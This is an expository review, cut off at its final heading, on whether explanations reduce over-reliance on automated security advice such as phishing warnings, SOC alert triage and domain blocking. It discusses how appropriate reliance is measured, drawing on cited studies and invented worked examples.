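# Over-reliance on automated security advice, and whether explanations reduce it

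## What automated security advice is and why explanations are attached to it

Automated security advice is a verdict or recommended action that software gives on a security question and a person then accepts or rejects. The software might judge whether an email is phishing (a message that poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or payment from its reader), whether an alert is a real attack, or whether the company should block a domain. Software answers these questions for far more cases than people could review, but a person still makes the final decision in a good share of them.

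People review automated security advice because the software is sometimes wrong. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications on tools that screen security alerts and concluded that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions to AI alone. Having a person make the decision only helps if that person can tell good advice from bad. People might ignore a tool whose reasoning they can't see, or they might accept all of its advice. Explanations are offered as a remedy for both problems. They give the grounds for the tool's verdict and range from a highlighted link to a paragraph written by a language model.

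### Three settings

An email filter checks a message's sender address, links and wording, and if they look suspicious, the mail program puts a banner above the message warning that it may be phishing. The recipient, who usually has no security training and is busy with something else, decides whether to believe the warning. If she believes a mistaken warning on a genuine invoice, a bill is paid late, but if she ignores a correct one, she may enable a much more serious attack. Ndichu and colleagues describe a typical attack that starts with an email written for one particular target and proceeds through stolen credentials, movement between machines and wider access rights to the copying of data out of the organisation. They cite an IBM figure of $4.88 million for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which is an average over breaches rather than over clicks on phishing emails.

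In a sizeable company, much of this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts raised by monitoring software on the network and on individual machines. Junior analysts do the first review, called triage, and decide whether to close an alert or pass it to more senior colleagues for a proper investigation. The advice they get may be a severity score, a label such as "benign", or a suggested next step. Investigating a harmless alert wastes time, but closing a real one leaves an attacker inside the network, and Ndichu and colleagues treat the potential damage as unlimited.

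Triage is hard because real attacks are rare. In one large SOC whose figures Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who closed every alert unread would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000. Suppose the SOC bought a screening tool that caught every real attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts, it would flag the 10 real ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a hundred would be right, so even diligent, well-trained analysts could start to dismiss them.

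Something like this happened in March 2023 with 3CX, a maker of internet telephone software. According to the security vendor Fortinet, security products began to flag the 3CX desktop program on 22 March, and many organisations took the warnings for false positives (harmless cases that a tool flags as malicious) and set exceptions for the program. 3CX also took the alerts for false positives. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reposted the account that 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, gave to The Register. His team dismissed an alert from the security product SentinelOne because VirusTotal, a service that checks a file against many antivirus engines, had given the program an all-clear. They checked again a few days later and got the same result. The SentinelOne alert was correct, because attackers had tampered with the program before it reached customers.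 Dissent (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*, relayed an Ars Technica report that the company had more than 600,000 customers and let a week go by. Galea's point that his team did not ignore the alerts seems fair enough, since they checked SentinelOne's verdict against VirusTotal's, although they believed the wrong one.

Software also recommends blocking domains, the names people use to reach websites. The decision may lie with a network administrator, who can block a site for one organisation, or with a registrar, the company through which the owner holds the name, which can cut it off for everybody. If a malicious domain is not blocked, people may type their passwords into a fake login page, but a mistaken block cuts users off from a legitimate site.

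In December 2024, the registrar for itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, disabled the site's entire domain after receiving a phishing report. Software from BrandShield, a firm working for the toy company Funko, had flagged a fan page on the site. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* reports that the site was down for several hours. Who was at fault is disputed. In Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*, the two companies blame the registrar, while itch.io's founder calls the report bogus and says the registrar ignored his reply. Rascal's *Funko inadvertently disables itch.io’s whole website, blames third-party brand protection* includes an allegation that the registrar acted through an automated process. If so, no one at the registrar decided whether to accept the report, and no one there would have read an explanation attached to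 it.

### Trust and reliance

Trusting a tool is different from doing what it recommends. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that draws mostly on aviation and industrial control, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An analyst may think highly of a tool but have no time to open it. Another may think little of it but follow its advice because four hundred alerts are left in the queue, so a questionnaire about trust would wrongly predict what both analysts do.

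Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case, which is harder to measure fairly than it sounds. Over-reliance can lead to a missed attack, as when an analyst closes a real intrusion because it was labelled "benign". It can also lead to a less serious error, as when an office worker deletes a genuine invoice because a banner marked it as "phishing".

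Lee and See give examples of both failures from outside security. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See attribute both failures to a mismatch between trust and what the machine can do. People misuse a machine that they trust too much and leave unused a machine that they trust too little. Calibration, meaning trust that matches the tool's real capability, would correct the overall mismatch, but it isn't enough for someone judging a single email. She may know that her filter is right 90% of the time and still not know whether it is right about this email. Her trust also has to change from case to case as the tool's reliability does, a property that Lee and See call temporal specificity.

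### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons at points along a map and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map never did, so the sensible policy was to trust the gauges and the map whenever the aid disagreed with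 them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little.

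The students with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, so removing it would have lowered their overall accuracy. We don't know how far the error rates carry over to a SOC. The participants were undergraduates who also had to operate a joystick, and professionals may be more careful. On the other hand, the students could check the aid by glancing at another corner of the same screen, while checking a security alert can mean going through logs on several systems, and people would probably skip a check more often when it takes more work.

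The two forms of error also differ in whether an explanation could help, because explanations can at best remedy wrong verdicts that somebody sees. When a filter wrongly flags an invoice, it shows a banner that can include reasons. It usually shows no banner when it lets a phishing message through, so there is nothing to explain.

The opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion, after the paper *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, with the true result after each, some made forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus over ten more rounds. The model outperformed the humans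 in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Seeing the model err put participants off. A dislike of black boxes doesn't explain this, because all the participants had heard what kind of data the model used. Analysts using a SOC tool whose flags are nearly all false alarms will see it err every day, whether or not they can see how it works. Participants in these studies also had to choose between using the model for all ten rounds and not using it at all, so their choice was more like a team's decision to drop a product than an analyst's judgement about one alert.

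Lee and See report a similar pattern with industrial automation, where trust tends to depend on the machine's worst behaviour and early unreliability does lasting damage. People then avoid using a system they distrust, so it has little chance to regain their trust. But Lee and See also found that people will go on relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one. These findings are probably the best reason in the older literature to hope that explanations might work, because what people seem to mind is not knowing when the system will fail.

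### The argument for explanations

The case for attaching reasons to security verdicts comes down to three premises:

1. People distrust tools they cannot see into, and abandon them.
2. People who do use such tools accept wrong verdicts along with the right ones.
3. People who can see the reasons for a verdict accept the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones.

If all three are true, explanations would seem to fix two opposite problems at once. Ndichu and colleagues describe both problems, calling opacity a persistent barrier to adoption and arguing that it invites over-trust or under-trust. Lee and See's earlier list of recommendations for designers begins with the warning "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust" and also advises showing operators a machine's process and intermediate results in a form they can follow.

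People who ignore a good tool should accept more of its verdicts, while people who accept its mistakes should accept fewer. An explanation that only makes the tool more convincing encourages both groups to accept more verdicts, including the wrong ones.

A made-up example shows how an explanation can increase both correct decisions and over-reliance. Suppose a tool gives 100 verdicts, 90 of them right, and an analyst accepts 70% of them with no ability to tell which are right. She accepts 63 right verdicts and 7 wrong ones, and rejects 27 right ones and 3 wrong ones. If an added explanation makes every verdict more persuasive, right or wrong, and her acceptance rate rises to 90%, she accepts 81 right verdicts and 9 wrong ones. Her correct decisions rise from 66 to 82, which would look very good in an evaluation, but her over-reliance also rises from 7 cases to 9, and she is no better at spotting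 errors. She has avoided 18 wrong rejections and added 2 wrong acceptances, so she is worse off if a wrong acceptance is more than nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection. It could easily be that much worse when a wrong acceptance means dismissing a real attack as benign and a wrong rejection means spending an hour on a harmless alert.

There is some reason to worry that explanations will increase reliance on advice simply by looking convincing. Lee and See cite one study in which pilots became more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and another in which more realistic images made people rely more on an aid that pointed out targets.

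The third premise holds only if an explanation reads differently when the verdict is wrong and the reader can notice the difference. Suppose a filter flags a genuine invoice, and the banner says that the payment link leads to a domain other than the supplier's. A recipient who knows that this supplier uses an outside billing firm can see why the filter was wrong, and pay. If the banner had said only that the message contained "suspicious elements", which could equally describe a real phishing email, she could have relied only on how much she already trusted the filter.

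## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

To find out whether people can tell right advice from wrong, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right and whether the person accepted it. There are four possible outcomes, since a person can accept or reject both right and wrong advice.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong verdicts that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right verdicts that they reject. Suppose a phishing filter is right 95% of the time and an office worker believes every verdict. Her over-reliance rate is 100%, because she accepts every wrong verdict, even though wrong verdicts make up only 5% of the total. Judging her reliance takes both rates, since anyone can bring over-reliance down to zero by rejecting every verdict.

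### A worked example

Suppose a tool labels each of 100 emails "phishing" or "not phishing" and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible verdicts, anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. One group of people sees only the verdicts, a second also sees explanation A, and a third sees explanation B instead. The figures are invented.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
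|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| All verdicts accepted (of 100) | 72 | 95 | 78 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 77 | 86 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 95% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% | 5% | 10% |

The number of correct decisions is the tool's 80 correct verdicts, plus the mistakes that people catch, minus the correct verdicts that they reject. Without explanations, people catch 8 mistakes and reject 20 correct verdicts, so they make 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if they had accepted every verdict.

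With explanation A, people make 77 correct decisions, nine more than without explanations, but only because they accept more verdicts of every kind. They catch one mistake instead of eight, and they still do worse than the tool alone. With explanation B, people catch 14 mistakes and reject 8 correct verdicts, so they make 86 correct decisions and are the only group to beat the tool. Yet they accept just six more verdicts than the group without explanations, so someone who looked only at overall acceptance would hardly notice the improvement.

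Compared with no explanation, A leads to 16 fewer wrong rejections but 7 more wrong acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

### Telling cases apart and being willing to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the job of spotting an AI system's bad outputs. The two things to distinguish here are right and wrong advice, not phishing and ordinary mail, and saying yes means accepting the verdict. The measure of how well someone distinguishes them is

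d' = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

The formula is based on the idea that readers find some verdicts more believable than others and accept those that seem believable enough. On average, right verdicts seem more believable than wrong ones by d'. An explanation that makes every verdict more believable by the same amount raises the acceptance rates for both right and wrong verdicts but leaves d' unchanged. To raise d', an explanation has to make right verdicts seem more believable relative to wrong ones.

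In the example, people without explanations accept 75% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, so d' is 0.674 − 0.253, or about 0.42. With explanation A, they accept 95% of both, so d' is 0 and they no longer distinguish the tool's mistakes from its successes. With explanation B, the rates are 90% and 30%, and d' is about 1.81.

However, the d' of zero for explanation A depends on a single email. If people had accepted 18 wrong verdicts instead of 19, d' would be about 0.36, not far below the figure without explanations. So d' is unreliable when people accept nearly everything and the sample contains few wrong verdicts.

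Response bias measures a person's general willingness to accept advice. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, so a negative figure means the person leans towards accepting. It falls from about −0.46 without explanations to −1.64 with explanation A. When a tool is more accurate than its users, leaning towards acceptance can improve their results even if they are poor at spotting its errors, which is how explanation A raises accuracy while d' falls.

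### What the person would have decided alone

Acceptance rates are a flawed measure of reliance because a person can agree with a tool without relying on it. Imagine an analyst who never looks at the tool's verdicts and is right about 90% of alerts, whether or not the tool is. Her answers match 90% of its right verdicts and 10% of its wrong ones. That gives her a d' of about 2.56, higher than with explanation B, even though she never judged the tool's advice.

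Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and another one afterwards. They leave out the cases where the first answer already matches the advice and calculate two shares from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people keep despite wrong advice.

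Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. An analyst who never looked at the tool would score 0 on relative AI reliance and 1 on relative self-reliance, so comparing the two scores would reveal that she wasn't using it.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews. After giving a first answer on each one, they saw a text classifier's prediction and could change their answer. Half of the participants also saw which words had counted towards the prediction. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

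People who saw the highlighted words corrected 38.9% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, compared with 29.6% of people who saw only the verdict. When the advice was wrong, they kept 69.5% of their right answers, compared with 71.9% in the verdict-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance, though that result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. It had no measurable effect on over-reliance.

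Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the 71.9% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice. These people gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice about 30% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice. Putting these group averages into the formula for d' gives roughly 0.04. The same calculation gives about 0.23 for people shown highlighted words, which is better but still poor.

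The two shares can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to more corrections than feature-based explanations, but people who saw examples were also less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Anyone who measured only corrections would have recommended the examples and missed this fall in self-reliance. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to almost 25%.

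Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer first has a drawback. People who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, and thinking a case through alone may itself reduce over-reliance. The procedure also differs from triage, where an alert typically arrives with a severity score. Answer-first experiments may therefore make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in a SOC.

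Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice* how to estimate reliance in studies where participants didn't answer before seeing the advice. For each case, they measure the share of an unaided control group that disagreed with the AI, then calculate how much lower that share was, proportionally, among people who saw the advice. This estimates reliance for the group but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

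They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews, using people's actual first answers where possible and this method otherwise. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.43 and a strong inclination to reject advice. In these data, people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. None of the datasets came from security, but the result is a reason not to assume that people generally believe whatever a machine tells them.

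Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 versions of AI advice from four of the datasets, most of which included an explanation with the AI's answer. Explanations did not consistently improve discrimination or make people more willing to accept advice across the datasets.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that not every accepted mistake should count as over-reliance. Suppose an analyst has good reason to believe that a tool is more likely than she is to be right about an alert. If she follows the tool and it turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied by the usual definition, even though following it was her best choice given what she knew.

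Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition also leads to a contradiction. When people with a tool do worse than the tool alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet researchers who break down the same results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much.

Guo and colleagues instead look at the cases where the person and the tool disagree, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person sides with the tool. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer with the better expected result. Someone who sides with the tool more often than the ideal decision-maker over-relies, and someone who does so less often under-relies. The measure describes a person's policy over many cases, so it can't show whether someone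 over-relied or under-relied on a single alert.

A person can have the ideal reliance level and still do badly. Suppose an analyst and a tool disagree on 40 alerts, and the tool is right on 30 and the analyst on 10. An ideal decision-maker, who could always tell which was right, would side with the tool 30 times and get all 40 alerts right. Now suppose the analyst also sides with the tool 30 times but picks those alerts at random. On average, she gets 22.5 right by following the tool and 2.5 by keeping her own view, for a total of 25, which is fewer than the 30 she would get by always following the tool.

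Guo and colleagues split the shortfall between the ideal score and a person's actual score into two parts. They imagine a decision-maker who sides with the tool as often as the person does, but in the best possible cases. Reliance loss is the ideal score minus this decision-maker's score, and it comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is this decision-maker's score minus the person's actual score, and it comes from following the tool in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the person's judgment with the tool's, which is the ideal score minus the score from always following the better of the two.

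In the example, that maximum gain is 10 alerts (40 − 30). The analyst who chose at random has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1.5 (15 ÷ 10). A colleague who always followed the tool would have a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. Telling the first analyst to trust the tool less would not help, because she already follows it the right number of times.

This distinction changes the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations improved people's scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging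 which questions to follow it on, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how capable the ideal decision-maker is assumed to be. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used a version that learns from the same answers it is scored on, so it performs better than anyone could in practice. They report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. Some mistakes, however, leave no sign that a reader could detect. If all of a tool's errors were like this, no explanation could improve on the best policy, which Schemmer and colleagues note would be to follow either the person or the tool, whichever was more accurate on average.

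Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where an AI tends to be right or wrong, rather than just describe how it reached its answer. For example, a phishing filter might display a note that it often misjudges invoices sent through outside billing firms, which would help recipients with the kind of email on which they need to overrule it.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy as poor substitutes

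Many studies measure something easier than discrimination, and trust questionnaires are the weakest substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the classifier more corrected more of their wrong answers but also gave up more of their right ones.

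Agreement with the tool does at least measure behaviour, but it has the same problem. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications and treated reliance as agreement with the AI's decisions. They found that people agreed more when the AI expressed high confidence. This finding is useful, but on such a measure explanation A would score higher than explanation B, by 95 to 78.

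A score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it pools right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised this score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons, but cautions against interpreting the increases as better judgement. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

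An experiment with confidence labels shows how much more one can learn from separate figures. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on half of them. After seeing the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were informative (high confidence for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was labelled high confidence, and most rejected right advice labelled low confidence. They also rated confident advice as more useful, so a survey of how useful people found the AI would have favoured labelling all advice high confidence.

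### Two questions to ask of any study

A study can support the claim that explanations reduce over-reliance on security advice only if it included wrong advice and reported separately how people responded to it. The result is easier to interpret if the study also recorded each participant's answer before they saw the advice, or included a control group that received none, but neither is essential. For example, an experiment on phishing warnings can meet the requirement without them by counting clicks after false alarms.

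The share of wrong advice matters too. Schemmer and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues both made half of the advice wrong. This gives them plenty of mistakes to study, but it may make participants warier than they would be with a tool that rarely fails. A lower, more realistic share requires many more cases or participants to produce as many mistakes.

But a study with no wrong advice can't detect over-reliance. In the worked example, such a study would include only the 80 right verdicts, and explanation A would score higher than explanation B, with 76 verdicts accepted compared with 72.

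## Whether opaque tools lose trust and go unused

Security teams have left much detection software unused, and one explanation is that they couldn't see how it reached its verdicts. But the software also raised many false alarms, and analysts had little time to review them. Any of these problems could make someone stop paying attention to a tool, and they usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused teams to stop using it.

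The word "opaque" has two meanings. In the strict sense, an opaque tool gives a verdict without reasons, such as a label that just reads "malicious". People also call a system opaque when nobody can follow its inner workings, which is true of large language models even when they give reasons for their answers. A SOC might refuse to use a tool that gives no reasons but readily use a language model that does.

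### Interviews from before language models

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022), and Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 for a 2023 study of machine-learning tools. Both samples came from several organisations and covered the whole range of SOC jobs.

SOCs made little use of machine learning at the time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons, drawn from Alahmadi's study and a similar one with 17 practitioners. The alarms were unreliable, and nobody could test the models well enough for a high-security environment. Explaining individual verdicts wouldn't address the second reason, even though it sounds like a complaint about opacity. A team that wants to know how often a model fails on its own network needs test results from that network.

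Mink's study is more directly relevant to the premise because it covered explanations as well as detectors. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (2026), Nath, Huang and colleagues, including Mink, discuss it alongside a study of six analysts in one organisation. They conclude from the two studies that adoption depends heavily on whether practitioners can understand a tool's output, judge how far to trust it and act on it. This is probably the best support for the premise in the older work, and analysts tend to say they want explanations when researchers ask. But it rests on what 24 people said about their tools, and an analyst who sincerely resents unexplained verdicts could still ignore the tool once it explains them.

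Analysts overwhelmed by false alarms don't always reject unexplained verdicts, either. Ndichu and colleagues, citing Alahmadi's study, say that analysts' ways of coping include suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. A severity score may come with no explanation, so here overload pushes analysts towards an opaque tool.

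In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't regard false alarms as a primary issue. Thurner and colleagues treat this result as an exception. According to them, the main problem was disagreement within the organisation, with managers watching metrics while analysts cared about usability. Such disagreement would be a fourth possible reason for a tool to go unused, and neither better accuracy nor better explanations would remove it.

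### Why a good detector is usually wrong

In the earlier example of an accurate screening tool swamped by false alarms, one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. False alarms still outnumber real ones when attacks are ten times as common. Suppose that software examines 10,000 events, 10 of which belong to attacks. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. The share of its alarms that are real is

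attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + harmless events flagged)

The detector catches 9.9 attacks on average (99% of 10) and flags 99.9 harmless events (1% of 9,990). It therefore raises about 110 alarms, of which 9% are real.

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. If a detector caught all ten attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless events, 9.1% of its alarms would be real. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms alongside the ten real ones, so roughly half would be real. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its error rates while forgetting how rare attacks are.

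About ten in eleven of the detector's alarms would still be false even if analysts could see every step of its reasoning.

Opacity could still make things worse by making each false alarm slower to dismiss. As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to clear a false alarm that comes with no explanation, but only three if the alarm names the file and the connection that triggered it. The opaque tool then wastes seven extra minutes per false alarm, so the time lost to opacity grows with the number of false alarms.

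| False-alarm rate | Time on false alarms, no grounds shown | Time on false alarms, grounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 false alarms) | 16.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 0.1% (about 10 false alarms) | 1.7 hours | 0.5 hours |

Showing the reasons saves nearly 12 hours with the noisier detector and a little over one hour with the quieter one. So analysts would complain much more about missing reasons when a tool is often wrong, even if they minded the lost time rather than the opacity. An interviewer who heard only the complaint could easily blame the tool's unpopularity on opacity, when a tenfold cut in false alarms would have saved 15 hours and removed most of the complaint.

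The time saved is worth having only if analysts still recognise the real attacks. They could also get down to three minutes by accepting reasons that merely sound reassuring.

### False positives in domain blocking

The largest set of records on this problem comes from the blocking of malicious domains. In *Indicator of Benignity* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues examined six years of complaints to one of the largest security vendors. The vendor's software flags an average of 1.6 million new domains a day as malicious, and firewalls at more than 65,000 organisations use the results. A customer who thinks a flagged domain is harmless can ask the vendor to change the verdict, and one of its researchers then investigates by hand. Most customers who ask are SOC analysts.

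From 2019 to 2024, customers filed 123,491 such reports, and the vendor accepted 98% of them. So analysts who disputed a verdict were nearly always right in the judgment of the vendor, which had no obvious reason to favor them. The 98% somewhat overstates how often they were right, since the vendor also accepted reports about domains that had been malicious when flagged but had since become clean, such as a hacked website whose owner had removed the malicious code.

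The roughly 20,000 reports a year, though few compared with 1.6 million new domains a day, don't measure the error rate or how often customers believed wrong verdicts. Nobody reports a block they never run into, and an analyst who believes a wrong verdict doesn't report it either.

They do show why false positives are hard to get rid of. Customers reported 97.7% of the domains only once, so a short list of exceptions wouldn't have prevented many complaints. Lists of popular websites, which vendors commonly use to avoid blocking them, would have covered at most 38%. Half of the complaints came more than 120 days after the vendor had flagged the domain, so a company that tried the product for a month would have missed many of the errors it would later discover.

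Liu and colleagues call fear of false positives one of the main concerns about deploying such detectors, but they cite earlier research for this and didn't measure it themselves. Three of the five work for a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, and their paper proposes a tool for finding false positives, so they have some reason to stress the problem. Still, wrongly blocking a domain does concrete harm, and they report that some of these errors cost customers money.

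The evidence that settled a dispute often had little to do with the detector's reasoning. Customers explained what the domain was for, or the vendor's researchers looked it up. For about 55% of the false positives, there were signs online that the domain was harmless. A customer who knows that a domain belongs to a supplier can reject the verdict without knowing why the software reached it. We can't tell from these records whether customers would have complained less, or kept more trust in the product, if every block had come with reasons, because the complaint form has fields only for the domain, its current and proposed categories, and an optional comment.

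### Language models in the SOC

Language models are a useful test of whether opaque tools lose trust and go unused, because their workings are hidden, yet analysts use them. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for a pilot and could decide when to use the model. More than half of them did first-line triage.

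Analysts mostly asked the model to interpret raw technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing. Exchanges were short, typically one to three turns. Use grew over the ten months, although a minority of analysts accounted for much of it, and the average was only about seven queries per analyst per month. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, an account of the project by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context they could use to make their own decisions.

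Analysts may have kept the decisions for themselves because they distrusted an opaque model, or because GPT-4 lacked the information to make them. It had no access to the company's security systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. Anyone who asked it whether a customer's alert was a real attack would have had to leave out much of what it needed to answer. In either case, analysts still used the model for jobs it could do, even though its workings were hidden.

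Thurner and colleagues asked more directly about obstacles. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for an average of 79 minutes each. Participants listed possible uses of language models, rated their impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Most said success depended on reliable output. Explainability was one of five technical challenges they raised, along with reliability, generic answers, fine-tuning and getting different systems to work together.

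About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups because a large encrypted transfer at night looks a lot like data theft. The manager understood why the model had made the mistake, but the alarms were just as much of a nuisance. The remedy was to tell the model about the backups.

Other participants objected to handing over the decision at all. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one, who wanted a system that gives the same answer every time. Consistency is different from transparency, since a system can give consistent answers without explaining them.

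These interviews can't rank the causes of distrust. Thurner and colleagues don't treat the number of people who raised a theme as a measure of its importance. Towards the end of each session, they gave participants a list of five risks that included made-up output and over-reliance but not opacity. The list may have drawn out more talk of errors, although the technical challenges came from an earlier part of the interview. They also recruited only people with experience of language models, turning away three volunteers who had none, so the study would have excluded anyone who avoided these tools altogether because they were opaque.

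Similar complaints appear elsewhere. Wong and colleagues interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals from 26 organisations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial use of language models, along with concerns about reliability, checking, data leaks and a lack of guidance from employers.

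Nath and colleagues analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025 without prompting from an interviewer. Nearly all came from a single forum, and nobody can confirm that the posters were security professionals. Posters liked that language models saved them time, but had strong concerns about reliability, security and privacy, limited autonomy, and cost. They also complained about how long it took to check the output.

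The forum posts suggest a division of labour much like the one at eSentire. People mostly discussed using general-purpose chatbots for tasks such as writing scripts and reports, where they kept control and could check the result fairly easily. They rarely described letting a model handle an incident from start to finish. If a script fails when you run it, you can tell it's wrong without knowing how the model came to write it. So users seem to care whether they can check an answer, and although an explanation might help them do that, they can often manage without one.

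### Adoption in 2026

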